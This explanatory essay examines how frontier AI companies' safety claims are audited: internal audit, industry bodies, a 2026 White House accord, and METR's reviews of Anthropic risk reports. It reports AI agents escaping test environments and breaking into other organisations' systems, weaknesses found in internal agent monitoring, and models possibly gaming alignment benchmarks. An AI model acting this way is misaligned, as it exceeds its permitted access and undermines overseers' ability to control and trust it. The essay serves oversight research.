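Writers on AI use the term much more loosely. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, applies it to several kinds of assessment by people outside the developer. The proposals it describes include audits of particular uses (such as hiring), private organisations that certify models, a government body that approves systems before release, and outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. These reviewers have very different amounts of power. An official who can refuse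 approval can stop a launch, while an embedded evaluator may have full access but no power to stop one.

The industry's usage is broader still. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes the practices of an association that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Its third-party assessors include outsiders who lend a developer extra expertise or staff during a busy period of testing. Their work can be valuable, but biologists who help a company build its own test are working as part of its team and are not checking its conclusions.

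In 2021 New York City required independent audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology reported that the law's scope appeared too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The auditors' independence from the employers mattered little if the law had them examine the wrong thing. So when a system card mentions third-party testing, a reader still needs to know who paid for it, who chose the questions, what the testers could see and whether they were free to publish.

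### For and against self-assessment

The best reasons for letting a company review its own model are that its staff know the model well and can see it being developed. The Frontier Model Forum stresses their deep knowledge of the systems and of how the company built them. Employees can watch a dangerous ability emerge during training and ask the engineers about it, while outsiders usually arrive near the end of development.

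But a company can give outsiders the same access. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that AI companies give outside teams "employee-like access" to verify whether the companies kept their safety commitments. If that is feasible, the access argument depends on how companies have chosen to work, which they could change.

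Expertise is also scarce outside the companies. The Forum found that few organisations could assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and that assessors' methods differed so much that their results were hard to compare. A poor outside review could be worse than none if it reassured people. But SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that some outsiders know things the developer's staff don't. The Forum accepts this for highly specialised or classified subjects, where a developer may lack the necessary data.

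Employees can also test each new version the day it appears, while an outside group has to negotiate a contract and security arrangements first. But the company causes part of that delay. SecureBio had to hurry because OpenAI gave it access only three weeks before launch, and an earlier start would have taken little of OpenAI's time.

The objection that outside review threatens secrecy is harder to answer. Every extra person who handles a model's weights, or a detailed account of how it helps with a pathogen, could leak or lose them, and a leak could cause the harm the review is meant to prevent. Assessors can work on the company's premises and computers, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. There is a reasonable case for using very few reviewers for the most hazardous tests, but that doesn't mean all of them should be employees.

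The main objection to self-assessment is the conflict of interest that Brundage and colleagues described. The risk of being ruined by a catastrophe gives companies a reason to be careful, but a company can lose only what it owns. Suppose, with invented figures, that launching a month early would earn a developer $500 million and carry a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $1 billion, twice the gain, so society would be better off if the company waited. But if the company is worth $50 billion, its own expected loss is at most $50 million, a tenth of what it would earn, so even a rational and honest company could approve the launch.

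Self-assessment also suffers from shared blind spots, because people who work together tend to imagine the same attacks. Outsiders help only if they think differently, and the field is so small that many assessors have trained or worked with the people they assess. Elon Musk suggested a way around this in September, when he called on the leading American companies and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" to test one another's models before release. Rivals would have the expertise, and some would be eager to find faults. But a rival benefits from a competitor's delay and would learn a good deal about its product. Companies that expect to be tested in turn might also agree to go easy on each other.

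A launch date also puts pressure on a company's own reviewers. An outside tester feels it too if the company sets the timetable, but the tester's career doesn't depend on the product shipping. An employee who thinks the company is moving too fast can argue or leave. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". A resignation can alert the public, but it also leaves the next review without someone who was willing to object.

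The arguments for self-assessment are good reasons for a company's staff to do much of the testing, but much weaker reasons for the same people to make the final judgment about what the results mean.

### An internal audit unit that answers to the board

One proposal would keep the reviewer's inside access but reduce managers' control over the reviewer. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) sets out how AI companies could adopt internal audit, a practice that dates back to the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies, banks and public bodies. The paper is a design exercise that draws on auditing standards and experience in other industries.

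A reviewer's independence depends mainly on whom they report to. In an internal audit unit, the chief audit executive reports directly to the board. The executive studies the company's risks and proposes what to examine over the coming months, and the board approves the plan, so a product manager who wants to protect a launch can't remove an item from it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly requires companies that sign it to assign responsibility for checking how they manage systemic risk and to report the results to the board or a similar body, but they can decide whether employees or outsiders do the checking.

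Gomez and colleagues divide the possible scope into three levels.

- *The model.* Auditors would ask whether the tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model can really do, and whether its safeguards hold up under attack. For Claude Fable 5.2, they might ask whether low feasibility scores from a 16-hour exercise justified Anthropic's conclusion about new biological weapons. This work needs scarce specialists and can hold up a release, and its findings go out of date quickly as attackers find new methods.
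- *The surrounding systems.* This covers security for the model's weights, access to unreleased models, monitoring and the response to incidents. Ordinary IT auditors already have many of the necessary skills, and the findings last longer because these systems change more slowly than models.
- *Governance.* Here the auditors look at committees, release decisions, and the rules for overriding advice. At OpenAI, they could check whether the Safety Advisory Group saw all the relevant results and whether the chief executive gave reasons for rejecting a recommendation. Such audits cost the least and disturb engineers hardly at all.

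The differences in cost could tempt a company to rely on the cheapest level of audit. But a company could audit its governance thoroughly, confirm that every required approval was signed, and still release a dangerous model because nobody had questioned the tests. Gomez and colleagues consider combining all three levels the most resilient approach, because auditors at one level can catch or compensate for a failure at another. They also found that outside reviewers of AI companies had mostly tested models or certified security, with little evidence that they had assessed governance or compliance with the companies' own safety frameworks.

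A company could employ all its auditors, contract out the whole function, or employ the chief audit executive and bring in outside specialists. An in-house team exposes fewer secrets than an outside provider but raises more doubts about its independence. Gomez and colleagues favour the mixed arrangement. The chief audit executive could see the most sensitive material and give the specialists only what each task required, perhaps in a secure room or for a limited time.

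They also consider how often to audit, from once a year to continuously. A yearly audit suits a committee structure that rarely changes but works poorly for models. Major releases came about every 110 days when they wrote, so there would be roughly three between audits. Frequent audits demand more of safety staff, who may already be short of time before a launch.

An internal auditor is independent of the managers but not of the company. The proposal follows earlier work by Jonas Schuett, who had warned of conflicts with release schedules, a shortage of expertise, and the difficulty of staying independent in a company still led by its founder. Reporting directly to the board offers little protection where the founder dominates it. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta. Since the auditors report to the directors, the public learns of the auditors' findings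 only if the company chooses to publish them.

### How the Frontier Model Forum sees outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum says that outsiders can complement a company's internal safety work but cannot replace it. It proposes two ways for them to check the company, in addition to helping it.

One purpose of an independent review is to confirm the company's own assessment. Assessors might rerun the company's tests, check whether those tests measure what the company claims, or examine the whole argument that leads from the results to the decision to release. Rerunning tests is especially useful when a model falls just below a threshold. It often reveals errors in how the company carried out a test, or shows that small changes in wording produce different scores. But it is expensive, and repeating a test exactly may be impossible if the method depends on company secrets.

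The other is to test the model with methods the assessors choose themselves, including attempts to break its safeguards. This makes them less likely to share the company's blind spots. Rerunning the company's tests will miss any ability it forgot to test for, but an assessor using different methods might find it.

Internal auditors and outside testers would catch different failures, so a company that wanted to find both kinds would need both groups. SecureBio, an outside tester, could find the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals. An internal auditor could determine whether OpenAI's rules required anyone to fix it, and whether the launch would have gone ahead regardless.

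The two papers differ more over who is in charge. Gomez and colleagues would have the board approve what the auditors examine. The Forum lists independence of judgement among the marks of an effective assessment, but leaves developers to engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". In practice, the company decides when outsiders come in and how deeply they look. There are sensible reasons for that, because testing an unfinished model can waste everyone's time, but it gives the company under review control over two of the five parts of independence.

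### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, six companies promised both internal and outside checks. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the people who signed alongside President Donald Trump were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; Elon Musk, for xAI; and the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The document is two pages long, including signatures, and reports differ on its title. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

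Each company that trains and deploys frontier models agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

1. *Internal controls.* The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. *An internal team.* These employees check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
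3. *An outside auditor or evaluator.* An independent body assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. *A committee of the board.* Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

This is close to the structure Gomez and colleagues proposed, with an outside auditor added. The wording about hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission during evaluations. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments.

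The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves (PBS News, *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development*, 2026). The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quoted the White House's account of the meeting. That account listed SpaceX, whereas the September reports had listed xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) set out the commitments in full.

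| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

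Oddly, each company is to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards have to exist. The auditor could use that month to learn how the company works, or to help draft the standards, in which case it would later be judging its own advice. The board committee is supposed to meet by the day the standards are due, so it may have little to review except whether they exist. As Stan pointed out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

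The accord also leaves each company to decide what "as intended" means. If a company intends its filter to stop 70% of dangerous requests and the filter stops 70%, an auditor would have to report that it works as intended. Two companies could therefore receive equally favourable reports for very different levels of protection.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to be the outside auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree to a scope too narrow to cover the serious risks, and still keep its promise. Desai's remedies include disclosing commercial relationships before the work begins, using defined criteria, having someone else review the auditor's work and, where appropriate, accrediting the auditors.

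Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules on who may do this work would probably bring her firm business. Accreditation could also exclude small research groups that know far more about testing models than an accounting firm does. Desai concedes part of this, writing that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of a system. Her criticism doesn't depend on her motives, though, because the third layer calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator" without explaining what would make one independent. Illinois will have to deal with the same question, since its law will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

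### An industry body that would certify the auditors

AI companies may try to decide for themselves what makes a reviewer independent. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a US-led organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the organisation would also be able to slow the industry if necessary. Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. He expected most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need highly skilled staff and a great deal of computing power.

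Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordinated testing and auditing on September 12, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on the idea with the other two. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed another report that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Nobody had specified what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

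The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but they went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The lack of federal oversight considerably weakens the comparison with FINRA. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. A body with neither compulsory membership nor federal supervision would depend on its members' willingness to stay when it told them something they disliked.

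An industry-funded body could still improve on the current arrangement. If every developer paid into a common fund and the body chose the assessors, no single company could punish a critical firm by taking its business elsewhere. But if the same developers appointed the body's leaders, they would still collectively control their auditors. Expensive testing standards could also hurt smaller competitors. Google could easily meet standards that cost $50 million, but they might put a small company out of business. The Straits Times reported that the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

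Even a fully independent body would need a way to act on its findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can spot flaws before release but "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. They also need agreed measurement methods, channels for reporting failed checks to people outside the company, and rules that require the company to fix the problem.

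### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

Much of this debate rests on the assumption that auditors go easy on the clients who pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested that assumption in a field experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, much as an AI company would under the accord.

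The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants. About half carried on as before. For the other half, the researchers and the regulator changed several things together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate.
- They sent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

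Repeat measurements at plants under the old system showed that 59% exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while auditors had reported only 7%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that some auditors had made them up. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not only due to replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

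The experiment is strong evidence that an auditor can be outside a company, hold the right qualifications and still produce worthless reports. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because the treated plants received every change. An AI standards body that copied only the central payment might see a much smaller effect.

Some of the Gujarat design would transfer fairly easily. A common fund could pay assessors, and a second group could repeat a sample of their tests, as the Frontier Model Forum describes for a company's own results. Random assignment would be harder because six companies signed the accord and few organisations can test their models, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many audit firms. If two assessors were qualified to test for biological risk, a random draw would give each company the same one again about half the time, and both assessors would have to protect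 every competitor's secrets.

Measurement is a greater obstacle. An inspector in Gujarat could put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. If a second inspector got a very different number, somebody had probably made a mistake or lied. But two competent, careful and honest assessors could disagree about whether Claude Fable 5.2 had reached Anthropic's higher biology threshold, so it would be difficult to reward accuracy or catch a flattering report.

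Gujarat's regulator could also impose costly penalties on plants, including closure. The plants with the highest readings had the most reason to expect penalties, and they reduced their pollution the most. If AI companies adopted central payment and random assignment, their auditors would probably write more candid reports, but the companies would still be free to launch their systems whatever the auditors found.

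## What outsiders found when they checked a company's conclusions

An inspector in Gujarat could check an auditor's reading by repeating the measurement. The nearest equivalent for an AI company is a review in which an outsider sees some of the internal evidence and judges whether it supports the company's conclusion. Anthropic is the best-documented case. The evaluation group METR published at least five reviews of Anthropic's arguments about the risks of its own models between October 2025 and November 2026.

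Such a review can show that the company's conclusion was right, that its argument supported the conclusion, and that the public could verify both. A company can achieve one of these without the others, for example by reaching the right conclusion through a faulty argument. Nobody can directly observe whether a risk was low, because an unlikely disaster usually doesn't happen even when it is more likely than the company thought. So "right" here means only that METR agreed with the conclusion after looking at the evidence.

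The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

### A right conclusion from a weak survey

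In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It based this partly on an internal survey about how people used Opus 4.6.

METR (2026) reviewed this argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the danger from AI that could greatly speed up research but not yet do the whole job.

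METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own evaluation results and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. Anthropic had reached the right conclusion, but that later evidence could not have informed its decision to release the model.

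METR published two versions of its review, an original and an update that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to its report, and advised readers to use the original. This was sensible, because a corrected report shows how well a company can argue after an expert has pointed out its mistakes. In March, METR (2026) had also published two versions of its review of a separate Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It found problems with the strength of the reasoning and doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough.

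### The October 2026 review of misalignment risk

Anthropic's next risk report, published on August 14, was 186 pages long and covered February to July 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, because it had found a gap in its filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic had based its earlier rating on protection that was partly missing.

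Part of the misalignment chapter's argument is that monitoring and other controls would probably limit the damage if a model had dangerous aims. Anthropic thought these controls were likely to prevent catastrophe from misalignment it already knew about, but only "somewhat likely" to do so in the worst case, where a model had undetected bad aims in every setting.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the whole chapter for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any of the text. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. These changes did not affect their conclusions.

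The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They relied mainly on a form of the inability argument, that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That argument gets weaker as models become more capable. If a developer could show that its training had produced a trustworthy model, or that its monitoring would catch an untrustworthy one, some of that confidence could carry over to the next release.

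Jurkovic and colleagues still called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The second criticism is more serious, because if the methods would have produced much the same reassuring results for a more dangerous model, those results are weak evidence that this one is safe.

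The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led METR's reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have prevented METR from disclosing this, but allowed it.

Anthropic's report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A capable model may well catch errors that tired employees miss. But Claude's opinion would be worthless if it were misaligned in the way the chapter describes, and readers can't use that opinion to tell whether Claude is misaligned.

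### How fast AI is accelerating Anthropic's research

METR published two more documents on November 5, both about a different danger. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a company could develop dangerous abilities faster than it can test for them or build safeguards. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, the company meets it when two things are true:

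1. It observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

The public version of Anthropic's August report described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

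The public statement was literally consistent with 1.97, but it would have been equally consistent with 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The criticism is fair, because under the company's own policy the situation counts as different at two.

METR had far more access for its own estimate than the October reviewers had. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people who worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. The team did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

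METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that this score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had before.

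The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, but it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other methods of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of the methods fitted the data about equally well. When the team included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR said this gap could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

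The threshold also depends on what caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR stressed that the estimate was subjective, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for the computers to run them, and may learn nothing useful from any of them.

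In its other November document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found that the August report had understated the acceleration, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra went further, reading the published evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted text.

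On November 10, Anthropic acknowledged in an amended filing for investors that it had met that threshold. It said it had based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's report may have influenced the timing, but Anthropic had told investors the week before that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

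### What Anthropic redacted, and why

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public can't see most of the reasons for METR's conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. The agreement let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered to its findings, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

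Anthropic also refused to let a committee of MPs see the unredacted report or the omitted information. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, had written to the company about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4. He said the material was highly commercially sensitive and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Sam McCandlish, who shares the final say on Anthropic's releases as Responsible Scaling Officer, had made a similar concession in November.

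Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would be useful to its competitors, and if they sped up too, the danger that METR was studying would grow. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell how much of the missing material would help a rival. METR saw the evidence and could have judged this, but it recorded the company's explanation without endorsing it.

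People have still drawn large conclusions from the published figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took the report as a sign that AI systems could, on a naive extrapolation, be less than a year from full recursive self-improvement, in which they build better AI systems. That forecast depends heavily on whether the true ratio is 1.3 or 3, and much of the evidence that might narrow the range is confidential.

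Across the three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports from May to November 2026, the company never combined a correct conclusion with an adequate argument and evidence that the public could check.

| Review | Was the conclusion right? | Did the company's argument support it? | Could the public verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026: risk from automated R&D, Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models | Yes, in METR's view | No; METR would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone | Partly; METR set out its objections but also used non-public material |
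| October 2026: risk from misalignment | Probably; this was METR's best guess | No; METR called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment | No; evidence missing from the public version made the monitoring look weaker |
| November 2026: risk from automated R&D, models of mid-July | Yes on catastrophic risk; doubtful on the early warning threshold | Only partly; the report understated the acceleration | Mostly not; the related assessment relied on evidence that Anthropic redacted |

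METR agreed each time that the risk of catastrophe was low, but largely because the models could not yet do much harm. A company with weak arguments may not notice when its models can do serious harm.

### How much weight METR's agreement can bear

METR depends on Anthropic for access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR was not independent enough, had too few staff, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

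The reviews are some evidence against the suspicion that METR is lenient with companies it is close to. METR called Anthropic's report far from adequate two months after publication, which an assessor trying to please Anthropic would be unlikely to do. But the criticism about authority still applies, because Anthropic admitted METR by choice and could stop doing so.

The terms also varied between engagements. METR (2026) had ten business days of access for its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary and approved the final text, but Anthropic could edit it in between. Anthropic could veto publication of the October review, but in November it could only redact non-public information, and METR had sole control of its methods and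 conclusions.

The formal terms of the reviews were a poor guide to how much the public learned. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, although it had a veto, but removed most of the key evidence from the November review, which had better terms. This is probably because the November team had seen far more confidential information. Greater access makes an assessor's judgement better informed, but more of the supporting evidence is then likely to be confidential.

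Even full access would not remove the scientific uncertainty that outside assessors face. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to much of the talk about auditing because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. There is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on an alignment benchmark may only have learned to do well on benchmarks.

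### Assessors who work inside the company

Most outside testers send requests to a model and study its answers. This can show what the model is able to do, but not whether the company's staff would notice if an AI agent misbehaved on the company's own computers. To judge that, an assessor has to see the monitoring software, the agents' permissions and what happens after an alarm.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, usually in the company's offices. An embedded evaluator can question staff, read internal documents and follow up an unexpected finding the same day. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

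METR carried out the first assessment of this kind in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. That one person could find these in so little time suggests that there were more. But the exercise covered only some of the monitoring systems, so it couldn't establish how well the monitoring worked as a whole.

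The second took place at OpenAI in July and August, after the company's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days on site investigating how the agents had behaved. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to use AI agents for much of the analysis, and these were often unreliable.

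Dario Amodei has since committed Anthropic to a permanent arrangement of this kind. Sam Altman of OpenAI has promised independent evaluators employee-like access, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella have expressed general support. Charnock and colleagues would set the following minimum terms:

- *Scope.* Evaluators examine the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and the alignment of the models.
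- *Access.* They see what employees doing similar work can see, and the company has to give a reason whenever it refuses a request.
- *Timing.* The assessment runs continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents.
- *Publication.* The evaluators publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company may redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators state whether any redaction matters to their conclusions.
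- *Response.* A named senior employee answers for what the company does about the findings, and serious unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body.

Continuous access would fix a weakness of the two pilots, which ended before anyone could check whether the companies had made lasting repairs. The rule on redactions would help less. Anthropic said in November that it redacted material because it was confidential and could accelerate competitors, and such material would probably count as sensitive under these terms too. METR already discloses which redactions matter, so the public might learn little more than it did in November.

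Companies have reasons to hesitate before letting evaluators into the building. Evaluators may overhear secrets unrelated to their work, discover misconduct that leads to a lawsuit, and take up safety staff's time. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated projects and making them wait before they can join a competitor. These precautions seem workable, because banks and nuclear plants operate under similar ones.

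The banking comparison, which Amodei also used, is limited because a bank supervisor works for the state and has legal powers that the bank can't withdraw. Charnock and colleagues accept that embedded assessments should eventually include a route to a government body for serious concerns that the company has failed to resolve.

### Testing by governments

Government institutes can also examine models before release. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 provided for voluntary testing, in which developers that agree to take part give the government 30 days of access. That is longer than METR had with Mythos 5.1 or SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra, so government testers could attempt tests that take longer, such as trials with human experts.

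The White House finalised a framework for this testing in August but had not published it by September. Keeping the test questions secret is defensible, since developers could train their models on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the general scope of the tests or to what happens when a model does badly. Without that information, readers who learn that the government tested a model can't tell whether officials examined its biological abilities for a month or ran a few security checks.

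The US institute is NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In late 2024, under its former name, it worked with Britain's AISI to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. AISI has continued to test Anthropic's models, including Fable 5.2, and has published findings that companies might have preferred to avoid. For example, during a cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5, an AI agent acted in ways the testers had not authorized, and AISI published an incident report. Anthropic's account of four security incidents did not cover this one, though the company said it planned to assess the records.

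AISI's report is useful because AISI does not sell the model. But the report describes an incident, while METR checked a company's whole argument about risk. A government institute could do that too if the developer shared its internal report.

### What a company gains and loses by opening its records

Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems before the reviewer arrives. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of records, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no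 others as serious.

Anthropic's openness brought it bad publicity. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) named only Anthropic in its headline because METR had assessed only Anthropic. A competitor that had refused outside assessment would have supplied no figure to report. Anyone who ranked developers by the number of published criticisms would rank the most open ones worst, and a chief executive who expects that has a reason to refuse the next request for access.

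Companies can reduce this penalty by submitting to the same review together. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside these companies could begin operating outside their control. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the four had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. xAI did not take part, so METR could not criticise its controls in the report.

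## Whether a review can stop or delay a release

METR could criticise Anthropic's arguments but had no power to stop or delay a model's release. A warning from an outside assessor or the company's own staff changes a release only if somebody with authority acts on it.

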